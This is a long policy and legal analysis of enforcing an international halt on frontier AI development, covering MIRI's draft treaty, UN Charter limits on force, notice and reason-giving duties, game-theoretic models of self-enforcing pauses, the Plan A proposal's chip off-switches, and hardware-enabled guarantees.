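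If a country obeyed these terms, they would stop it from collecting chips as a member and then leaving with them. But a government that wanted to resume training would have little reason to obey, since it would have to announce its plan a year ahead and give up its chips first. It would do better to cheat quietly and stay in the treaty, like the Iranian member of parliament who wanted a bomb before an exit. The terms would also be hard to apply to the United States or China, because each would apparently keep its Council vote during the notice period and could use it to reject any plan for who takes its chips.

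Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that drafters could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would reduce the need for an airstrike. But hackers would have an obvious target, and a government might be tempted to use its switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

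### Whether a treaty can permit force

Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that the speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. The parties cannot widen that right by treaty, because under Article 103 of the Charter a state's Charter obligations, including the ban on force, prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The self-defence argument therefore justifies force only where the Charter already allows it, and a state's fear that a laboratory is careless would rarely be enough.

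Consent is a better basis for action between parties. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, and by signing Article XII it arguably does so in advance. But a government facing action against one of its data centres will probably withdraw its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether the earlier consent still counts. If a court found that Article XII conflicted with the ban on aggression, the rest of the treaty could also fall, including the training limits. Most lawyers regard that ban as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void as a whole.

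Consent cannot justify an attack on a country that never signed. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, so the "rogue" data centre Yudkowsky describes would not be breaking any obligation its government had accepted. A former party may still be bound, because a treaty can provide that some of its terms survive withdrawal, although the Charter would still prevail over those terms.

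The Security Council could supply most of what is missing by imposing training limits on every UN member and authorising force to uphold them, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution. The website draft gave all five permanent members a seat on the Executive Council. The later draft leaves out Britain, France and Russia at first, which looks unwise because any of them could veto the resolution.

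The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show that powerful states sometimes act alone, but give little support to the view that they may lawfully do so. The UN sanctions on Iran, and those on North Korea after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, were collective decisions. No government claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, and lawyers still dispute the legality of the 2025 strikes on Iran. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, Britain relied on the contested "revival" argument.

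### Why write it down

The drafters' main argument, which does not depend on precedent, is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and that a government which understood this might attack regardless of any treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares the agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face a common danger. Stating the threat of attack openly should make it a better deterrent, and it lets the treaty restrict how, why and for how long a party may use force.

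This is a good argument if most leaders come to share MIRI's view of the danger. Article XII is stricter than MAIM, under which a rival can attack on its belief alone. If leaders remain divided, though, the article would mainly give a respectable justification to a government that wanted to attack for other reasons.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus has a clause similar to the one in MIRI's draft. It allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone, if they could not act together, with the "sole aim" of restoring the order that the treaty had created. Turkey invoked the clause when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The coup's leader resigned within days, but Turkey began a second offensive in August, and Turkish troops still hold more than a third of the island. MIRI's draft sets tighter limits, since it bans permanent occupation and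 requires a public statement of when the action will end. But Turkey also began with a purpose that the treaty recognised, and no impartial body had the power to tell it when to stop.

Smaller countries could object that Article XII would bind only them. The United States and China can apparently block any finding against themselves, and attacking either would risk nuclear war. The drafters could reply that these two would watch each other more closely than anyone else. Inspectors from both must approve every training run above 10²² operations, and the treaty's technical body must share all its information with both. Those are serious checks on declared training, but they would do less to expose a hidden cluster, the case Article XII is meant for.

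### A switch that needs several hands

Multi-Sovereign MAIM, a 2026 proposal, would spread the power to stop a project more widely. Members would move most of the world's frontier computing power to a few remote sites under an international organisation, which could cut off a country that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also switch off chips remotely, independently of the organisation. In extreme cases a state could still attack a site on its own, though only the strongest members would have the means.

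Requiring several members to agree makes a mistake much less likely. Suppose each of 20 members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a harmless project is dangerous. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 88%, but the chance that at least six (30%) do is about 1%. If a project really is dangerous and each member has a 50% chance of recognising it, six or more will do so 98% of the time. These figures are too optimistic for governments that share intelligence, because one bad source could mislead all six. Still, wrongly using a switch would waste some computing time, which is far less harmful than a mistaken airstrike that could kill people and start a war.

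MIRI's later draft has these thresholds almost backwards, because every Council member must agree to an inspection, while a country can launch an airstrike without anyone else's agreement. Multi-Sovereign MAIM corrects this for the switch but still allows a country to launch an airstrike alone as a last resort, so one frightened government could still act on a false alarm. It would also be harder to negotiate, because every member would have to give up national control of its large chip clusters at the start, which MIRI's draft requires only of countries that leave.

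## Duties to notify, consult and give reasons

A government that keeps the right to decide for itself can still accept duties about how it decides. It can promise to notify other governments before it acts, consult them and give its reasons. Governments accept these duties more readily than they accept a judge because they still make the decision themselves.

Notice gives the accused state time to stop the prohibited activity or prove that it isn't taking place. Consultation can correct a mistaken suspicion. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was meant for a secret reactor or a plutonium plant. After months of talks North Korea let American inspectors in, and in May 1999 they found largely empty tunnels that were poorly suited to either use. Giving reasons commits a government to a version of the facts that others can check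 later, as the Iraq Survey Group checked the claims made in 2002 about Iraq's weapons.

### Three months to object

The general law of treaties already contains all three duties, in Articles 65 to 67 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A state that claims a legal ground for ending or suspending a treaty, such as another party's serious breach, must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why. They have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency", and the state may go ahead if none of them does. If a party objects, they must all seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, any of them can start conciliation, which produces only a recommendation. The convention provides for the ICJ to hear a dispute only if it concerns a peremptory norm.

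Hungary gave much shorter notice in 1992. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube but later abandoned its share of the work. On 19 May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later, partly because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river on its own. In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment of 1997, the ICJ held that the termination was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river. A government that left an AI agreement because it expected its rival to resume training would be in a similar position.

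Both sides in that case accepted that Articles 65 to 67 at least broadly reflect customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the convention. This matters for AI because the United States has never ratified the convention.

### A duty to inform, with a gap

Trade law requires less. During the Falklands war of 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina. Argentina complained, and in November GATT members adopted the *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982). Under the decision, governments should inform other members "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures they take under the security exception. Governments keep the right to withhold information, so the government that acts also decides how much to disclose. The decision sets no deadline and does not call for reasons.

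Its most useful provision is that affected members keep their full rights, so a government that receives a notice and says nothing has not conceded that the measure is justified.

### Letters to the Security Council

The duty to report self-defence is stricter on paper. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report their measures "immediately", though it does not specify what the reports must include.

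*A historical overview of reporting under Article 51* (Sievers and Daws, 2021) counts 16 cases of reporting in the 40 years before the ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment and 79 in the 33 years after it, about six times as many per year. In that judgment the Court said that the lack of a report might indicate that a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence. The increase suggests that even a mild legal penalty can improve compliance, although the end of the Cold War, which made the Security Council more active, probably helped too.

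The most detailed study, *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green 2015), found 200 reports from 1998 to 2013, but 103 came from Iraq, which reported each alleged violation of its airspace by American and British aircraft separately. By a rough estimate, states made 141 claims of self-defence in those years, so the other 97 reports imply a compliance rate of 69%. The true rate is probably lower, since many states reported the same action two or three times.

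Most states reported within about a week, but they said little. About three quarters of the letters were only one or two pages long. Only three of the 200 letters mentioned proportionality, the legal test of whether a state has used too much force, and only one of those seriously tried to show that the state's action met the test. In 1998 Eritrea sent 11 pages about its conflict with Ethiopia but devoted only one line to its own military response.

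The Council made little use of the letters. Green found no formal Council decision in those 16 years that referred to one, and no member that mentioned one in an open meeting. *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) quotes a Mexican delegate who did not know whether the Council did anything with the letters "beyond acting as a filing office".

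Other governments seldom respond either. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), in *Quantum of Silence*, conclude that most conduct and legal positions on the use of force draw no public reaction from other states. In *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, they give one possible reason, which is that UN members apparently do not routinely learn of the letters. Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, argues that a state's silence counts as acceptance of a claim only if, among other things, the state knew of the claim and the circumstances called for an objection. Governments outside the Council can be presumed to know of a letter only once the UN lists it in its record of Council practice, which has run years behind. This makes it harder for a few powerful states to change the law through unanswered letters, but it also leaves many of their claims unchallenged.

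Recent American practice shows how loosely a state can read "immediately". The United States reported its 22 June 2025 strikes on Iran five days later, in a letter dated 27 June, and took ten days to report the war that began on 28 February 2026. The United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) states that Iran had "massively expanded" its production of ballistic missiles since June 2025, but gives no figures. Still, critics had a definite statement to test, and within days Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argued in Just Security that the letter identified no legal basis for the attack.

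### Travel bans in the pandemic

The *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which bind almost every country, are closer to what an AI agreement would need. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives expert advice in an emergency, and Article 43 of the regulations lets each state take measures that go beyond that advice. Those measures must not restrict travel more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well.

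A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons and scientific evidence. The WHO may ask the state to reconsider, and an affected country may ask for consultations. The state must review the measure within three months, but nobody can order the state to withdraw it.

On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, and its expert committee advised against travel restrictions. By 29 February, 38 states had reported measures that significantly interfered with travel, according to the WHO (2020). By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had travel restrictions, according to *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

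These figures do not give a compliance rate, because they are more than three weeks apart and the second includes territories and perhaps milder measures. *The adoption of international travel measures* found that 60% of WHO members had some measure in place before the emergency declaration, but the most common was health screening, which states do not usually have to report. The evidence that the reasons were poor is better. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* criticises governments for imposing travel bans without giving public health justifications.

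Even a conscientious government would have struggled to show that its ban was necessary. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* notes that the legal criteria proved "somewhat malleable", partly because the scientific evidence was limited and changing quickly. Evidence about AI capabilities is also limited and changes quickly.

The pandemic also showed how a duty to report can discourage honesty. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported a dangerous capability in one of its laboratories might likewise face sanctions that it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

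### What France owed Djibouti

A court can check whether a state gave reasons even when the treaty leaves the decision to that state. The leading case began with the 1995 death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who was advising Djibouti's justice ministry. Djibouti first treated the death as suicide, but French investigators came to suspect murder. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its case file under a 1986 treaty on cooperation in criminal matters. The treaty let a state refuse if it considered that helping would likely harm its security or other essential interests, but required it to give reasons for any refusal.

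The French investigating judge decided in February 2005 not to release the file, because it contained intelligence documents. In June France told Djibouti that it would not send the file, but did not say why.

In *Djibouti v. France*, decided in June 2008, the ICJ held that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith. France therefore had to show that its reasons were of a kind the treaty allowed. The investigating judge's reasons met this test, and the Court did not ask whether releasing the case file would really have harmed French security. WTO panels have since gone somewhat further by also asking whether a measure could plausibly serve the security interest.

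France said it had sent Djibouti an earlier letter citing the security clause, but could not prove it. The Court added that citing the clause would not have been enough. France owed "some brief further explanation", which would have helped show its good faith and let Djibouti see whether a different request might succeed.

The Court found unanimously that France had broken its duty to give reasons, and decided that this finding was a sufficient remedy. Djibouti had learned the reasons for France's refusal only through the case, but since they were now known, the Court did not order France to hand over the file or even to write the missing explanation.

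This review is weak, but it would identify a government that had no reason or an irrelevant one. The review also depended on the investigating judge's note of February 2005. Without a record from the time, the Court would have had to consider whether French lawyers had thought of the reason later.

### Conduct or only wording

Governments adjust how they word their justifications. When India bombed a target in Pakistan in February 2019, it called the raid a "non-military pre-emptive action". According to Sievers and Daws, several legal commentators concluded that India had carefully avoided claiming self-defence. Israel wrote to the Security Council twice that year about its strikes without using the term "self-defence". Britain's legal advice before the Iraq war became firmer when the military chiefs asked for a clear answer, but the plan for war did not change.

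Evidence that reasons affect conduct is harder to find, because attacks that governments decide against for lack of a justification leave little trace. In one such case, President Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007, telling Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless US intelligence agencies said Syria had a weapons programme. Israel attacked anyway, but it had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so the need for a justification probably explains only part of the difference.

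A duty to give reasons seems more likely to change a state's decision if it applies before the state acts. In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they know in advance that they must explain a decision to an audience whose views they do not know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Most of the experiments were on students, not ministers, but the result fits the record of Article 51 letters, which states usually write after they have started using force and which mostly defend what they have done.

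### Evidence a state cannot show

A government may have good evidence that it cannot publish. If the United States announced that a Chinese data centre was training a forbidden model, the details might expose an informant or a tapped network. Green notes that states tend to report in more detail once fighting has ended, as Cambodia and Thailand did after their border clashes in 2008. A state that acts covertly cannot report without revealing its role, so duties of notice would do little to restrain sabotage like Stuxnet.

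A state can, however, give reasons without disclosing its evidence. France could have told Djibouti that the file contained intelligence documents without showing it any of them. A state can also share the evidence itself in a closed meeting. In February 1993 American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board then demanded access to the sites. The agency could compare the photographs with its own plutonium measurements. Security Council members who heard Powell describe Iraq's mobile factories in 2003 had no independent measurements to check his claims against and could not question Curveball. Confidential disclosure is therefore most useful when recipients have independent facts or can question the sources.

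### A procedure for an AI halt clause

Suppose one party to a halt agreement concludes that another has resumed forbidden training, and wants to respond by refusing to sell it chips or by resuming its own training. The procedure below would leave that decision to the first party but regulate how it acted. It would not cover the use of force, which the UN Charter would still govern.

| Part | Rule | Closest precedent |
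|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice to every party 30 days before acting | Vienna Convention, but with a shorter period |
| Contents | The condition, the facts claimed, the number of independent sources, the planned measure, why a milder one would fail and what would end it | Vienna Convention, *Djibouti v. France*, Health Regulations and the Protective Action statement in MIRI's draft |
| Consultation | The accused party replies within five days and may offer an inspection | MIRI's draft and the Health Regulations |
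| Confidential disclosure | Three examiners with security clearance see the evidence within ten days and report whether it supports the claim | The IAEA board meeting of 1993, loosely |
| Emergency exception | The party may act at once but must give notice within 48 hours, and the measure ends after 30 days unless the examiners support the claim | "Special urgency" in the Vienna Convention and the 48-hour rule in the Health Regulations. The automatic end is new |
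| Later review | After three months, a panel compares the notice with what is then known and checks for good faith | Health Regulations for the timing, *Djibouti v. France* for the test |

The 30-day notice period is a compromise. In 30 days, the hidden cluster in the earlier example could perform about 10²⁵ operations, so a guilty government could complete one large training run while the others waited. The Vienna Convention's three months would allow three such runs. A notice period of only a few days would leave little time for an inspection, which is the most likely way to discover a mistake.

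Most writers of Article 51 letters leave out the awkward parts, and set headings for the notice would make that harder. A government that had to state how many independent sources supported the claim that Iraq had mobile factories would have had to check how much of it depended on Curveball. The examiners would also keep a dated copy of the evidence, so that nobody could add better reasons later.

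Governments would be tempted to overuse the emergency exception, so drafters could limit it to measures that a government can reverse, such as a ban on chip exports. A party that wanted to resume its own training would have to wait the full 30 days, because it could not undo what it learned from a training run. Waiting would put that party at a real disadvantage if the accusation is true and the rival is moving quickly.

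The later review needs consequences, since a finding alone, like the one against France, would deter few governments. A party whose claim failed could lose the emergency exception for two years. A panel could also treat a missing notice as evidence of bad faith, as the ICJ suggested for missing Article 51 reports. Suspending the exception has no clear precedent, and governments would probably resist it.

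Other parties also need to see the notices. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) proposes a public database of Article 51 reports, updated as they arrive, and guidelines on their contents. An AI agreement could include both from the start, along with a request that each party record within 30 days whether it accepts the claim in a notice, rejects it or is undecided. Many small countries have no AI specialists to assess such a claim, so an answer of "undecided" should not count as consent.

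## When a halt could hold without an enforcer

Duties to notify and explain may make a government more careful, but they do not give it a reason to keep a halt when it would gain by cheating. Without an enforcer, that reason has to come from how the other side would respond. In 1980 the economist Lester Telser defined a self-enforcing agreement as one that each party keeps only because it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. No third party decides whether someone has violated the agreement, and an injured party's only remedy is to end it. The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 held on roughly these terms for almost three years.

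Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the idea to environmental treaties, which also have to make countries want to join. His best-known example of a successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

### How quickly an answer has to come

Suppose two governments each earn *R* points a month while both keep a halt and *P* points a month while both race. A government that cheats while the other keeps the halt earns *T* points a month, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Let *d* be the value of a point next month relative to a point now. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and the halt might end for an unrelated reason, such as a change of leader.

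The other government needs *k* months to discover the breach and answer it by resuming its own development for good. This delay is the response window. Keeping the halt is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth *T* a month for *k* months and *P* a month after that, which comes to [*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* × *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Setting the first at least as high as the second and rearranging shows that cheating does not pay if

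*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a cheating state gains each month before the response begins, and the denominator is what it loses each month afterward. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is one half. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*^6 is 0.53 and *d*^7 is 0.48, so the halt holds with a response window of six months but fails with one of seven.

A *d* of 0.9 describes an impatient government, one that values a point a year away at only 28% of a point today. With *d* at 0.99, the halt would hold even if the response took more than five years. A larger gain from cheating shortens the time available. If cheating earned 10 points a month instead of 5, the response would have to come within two months.

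Meeting the condition makes a halt possible but does not guarantee one. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

Telser also showed that a fixed end date can undermine an agreement. If one government cheats in the last six months, the agreement will end before the other can respond, so both have reason to cheat then. If both expect this, neither has any later cooperation to lose by cheating in the months before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the start of the agreement. This is probably less serious for AI than for an ordinary contract, because a government that begins cheating near the end has little time to build a lead.

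### Answering breaches that never happened

So far the example assumes nobody makes a false accusation. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that assumption in a 1984 model of business cartels. In the model, firms agree to limit output to keep prices high, but can observe only the market price. A low price may mean a member has secretly sold too much, or just that customers bought less. The firms respond to any price below a certain level with a price war of fixed length, then go back to the agreement.

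In the model nobody cheats, so every price war starts from a false alarm. The firms know this but still fight, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices. Governments observing a halt could likewise have to respond to suspicious evidence about a rival they believe is innocent.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a false alarm ends the halt for good. Both an honest government and a cheat face this risk, so it has the same effect as lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95). The longest response window that still deters cheating drops from six months to four. The halt would also have only a 54% chance of lasting its first year.

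A temporary response to cheating does less damage. If the response window is three months, five months of racing followed by a return to the halt would be enough to make cheating unprofitable in this example. But the race would leave both governments with more capable models, perhaps beyond the point where they had agreed to stop, whereas firms can return to their old prices after a price war. A temporary ban on chip exports would be easier to undo than a race.

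### A lead that nobody can answer

The condition also assumes that the other side's response still works when it comes. Suppose instead that a breach has some chance of giving the cheating state a lead so large that it keeps earning 5 points a month whatever the other side does. The halt then fails if that chance exceeds 6% with a six-month response window, or 31% with a three-month window.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reach a similar view without a formal model. They think an agreement on AI is possible only if any advantage is limited and nobody can keep it secret for long. They are fairly hopeful about both conditions because they expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Many supporters of a halt instead expect that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do the research. If these supporters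 are right, threats to resume development will be least reliable in the situation that worries them most.

### What inspectors might learn

Shortening the response window usually means letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

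Vaynman and Volpe think arms control is especially difficult for AI, which they place in a "dead zone". An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms and training data, and much the same technology could be running the country's logistics, drones and businesses.

Suppose that in the earlier example each government loses one point a month from exposed secrets for as long as inspections continue. The longest workable response window then falls from six months to three, so inspections are worth having only if they produce an answer within three months. A loss of two points a month would cancel the whole gain from the halt. These losses favour inspection methods that reveal little, such as counting chips, even though such methods also prove less.

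### Known and unknown thresholds

A halt might need less enforcement if everyone feared the same catastrophe. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea for climate change in a 2012 experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common effort. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each, and every token returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, every member lost €15.

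Students could propose targets and make pledges before they gave, but neither was binding. When they knew the threshold was 150, most groups cooperated well enough to avoid the loss. Making the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, did little harm. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe became almost certain.

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold, a student whose nine partners each give 15 tokens can pay €6 to give 15 as well, or lose €15. With the uncertain threshold, each token above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who gives the token, and the token also returns 5 cents, for a total of 20 cents. No student has a selfish reason to pay €1 for that, although the token is worth €2 to the group.

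With these payoffs, contributing a €1 token is worth it to the giver only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 tokens. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found such a dividing line. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide.

Nobody knows the capability at which AI development becomes catastrophic, and expert estimates cover a far wider range than the one used in the experiment. Drafters can put an exact number in a treaty, as MIRI does with its limit on training runs, but that does not establish where the danger begins. A government that went slightly over the limit could expect a clear benefit and only a small increase in risk. The students who faced an uncertain threshold could also agree on a target, but they still failed to avert the experiment's catastrophe.

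An exact number still makes a breach easier to recognise, so it supports the threat of a response even if it does little to create a shared fear. A vague condition, such as AI doing "most" of a laboratory's research, has neither advantage. But the experiment may understate the chances of a halt holding between two countries, because each student was one of ten and had one chance to give, whereas two governments could watch each other for years and respond.

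### A clock inside the agreement

A halt that works at the start may stop working later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

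In Gan's game, the two governments agree on a level of inspection and pay for it. Each then either pauses or secretly advances. If inspectors discover an advance in time, the other government can restart its own programme. Each government gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A secret advance that the other government doesn't answer in time earns 3.2 and leaves the other government with 0.6. The threat to restart is believable because a government gets more from racing (1.0) than from staying paused while the other advances (0.6).

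Cheating yields 3.2 if it goes undetected, which is 0.7 more than pausing. If inspectors catch it in time, it yields 1.0, which is 2.2 less than if it had gone undetected. Cheating therefore stops being better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one in *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383.

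Each government gains 1.5 points from a joint pause compared with a race, but would lose 27 points to an inspection system that averages one discovery a month. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, discoveries a month, which is about one every 18 months. At that rate, inspection deters the follower only if *w* is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster, the inspection needed to deter it would take away more points than the pause adds.

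Catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same initial capability as one that starts on the first day, but more chips.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Will both governments pay? |
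|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes, barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

After 18.9 months, catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, neither government would renew the agreement on the same terms, even though the gap between their models has not changed.

Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration, so how the date changes with the assumptions is more informative than the date itself. Halving the cost of inspection extends the halt to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a halt from the start. If the leader takes two months to restart after a discovery, the halt lasts only 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so no halt would be possible at the original inspection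 cost. The halt can last longer, 25.5 months, if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, because this makes the halt more valuable to each.

Deterrence in this model also gives only weak protection. An inspection system with a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time makes cheating unattractive, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that success rate below 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either government would pay for. A leader who misjudged the odds or liked taking risks could still defeat the agreement.

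### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan's test matters most for Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and that they want to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

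Plan A does not rely on a deal lasting indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, reports the plan's estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until people could train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. The two governments would therefore have to use the pause to make AI safe before either happens.

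Five years is more than three times Gan's 18.9 months, but the comparison is a little unfair to Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites the plan's figures, in which computing power grows much more slowly after 2034, doubling every one to three years. For two equally advanced countries in which a 12-month lead would be decisive, Gan's formula gives a halt of 12.4 months if computing power doubles every six months, about 22 months if it doubles every year, and about 60 months if it doubles every three years. A five-year pause is therefore just possible at the slowest rate in the plan, if Gan's other numbers are right.

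Other features of Plan A make cheating faster than this formula allows. Companies could keep inventing new algorithms as long as they published them, and an international consortium would ban the dangerous ones. A government that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once, and it would also have the chips it had added before the pause. Forethought estimates that computing power will grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who average one discovery every 18 months would be too slow to stop it.

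Forethought therefore leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments ban new chip production and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, catch-up time would then stop falling, since it falls only because computing power grows. Forethought admits that software progress might produce more compact designs whose reasoning is harder to read than that of today's large models, and that new algorithms leak to secret projects in a way that chips do not. But governments could add chips later if the software route proved too dangerous, whereas getting rid of existing chips would be much harder.

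### Off-switches

In these models, states respond to a breach by resuming development. This requires no permission or new technology, but it restarts the race that the halt was meant to stop and is useless against a rival that has already won.

Plan A offers a stronger answer. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need the same messages from the United States. Each government could also physically destroy the other's data centres, which would be a use of force rather than a remote shutdown.

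Forethought worries most that nobody would use these powers. If the United States broke the deal and China shut down American chips, the United States would do the same to China, and both economies would lose chips they had come to depend on. China would also be weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's projection for 2040, the United States has somewhat less than twice China's computing power. After a mutual shutdown, each country would have only what it had kept in storage, and the United States would have ten times as much as China. China might well prefer to join the race rather than shut down American chips.

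The suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but in the Chinese ship case a person stopped the operation only by rechecking the evidence, and nobody could do that if the strikes were automatic. A smaller switch that let each government turn off a tenth of the other's chips for a month seems better. A government would lose less by using it, so the threat would be easier to believe, and a mistake would be easier to repair.

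A switch also does not settle whether anyone has broken the rules. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, points to a fictional episode in the plan, set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a way to make AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique objects that a deal is supposed to provide a better procedure than this, especially when the alternative is shutting down each other's economies.

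Like MAIM's critics, it adds that AI offers no signal as clear as a missile launch. The nearest equivalent would be a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, deciding that a launch may have happened. A reply from Plan A's side says that openness about research and the off-switches would together still improve on the present situation, and invites critics to propose a better structure. The reply is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a starting point, but it also concedes that the United States and China would still each decide for themselves what was too dangerous, with much more powerful weapons to use if they disagreed.

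### Rules built into chips

Governments could reduce the number of such decisions by agreeing on a rule in advance and having the hardware apply it. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block uses that broke an agreed rule. A government would then have less reason to accuse its rival based on a satellite photograph, and there would be fewer breaches to punish if the chips blocked them.

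Each country would have to trust that the other had not hidden a way to bypass the processor. The NSA, for example, has been suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. One solution is for two rival blocs to build a processor each and put both on every chip, which locks if their outputs differ. A country could then trust the chip without trusting either processor, provided that the blocs did not secretly work together.

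Inspectors would also watch the factories and take finished chips apart. If they tested one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and about a 10% chance if there were 100. This sampling rate may be good enough against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It is poor protection against theft of a finished model because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device.

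Older chips would lack the processor, so governments would still have to find and register them. Someone would also have to decide when to change the rules as AI develops. The chips would show whether a run broke the agreed rule, but the two governments could disagree about whether it was still the right rule.

### A cartel of leading powers

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments can limit AI itself, so they suggest a different bargain, in which the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, and require them to show their reasoning in a form people can check. They would sell military AI only to countries that followed the same standards.

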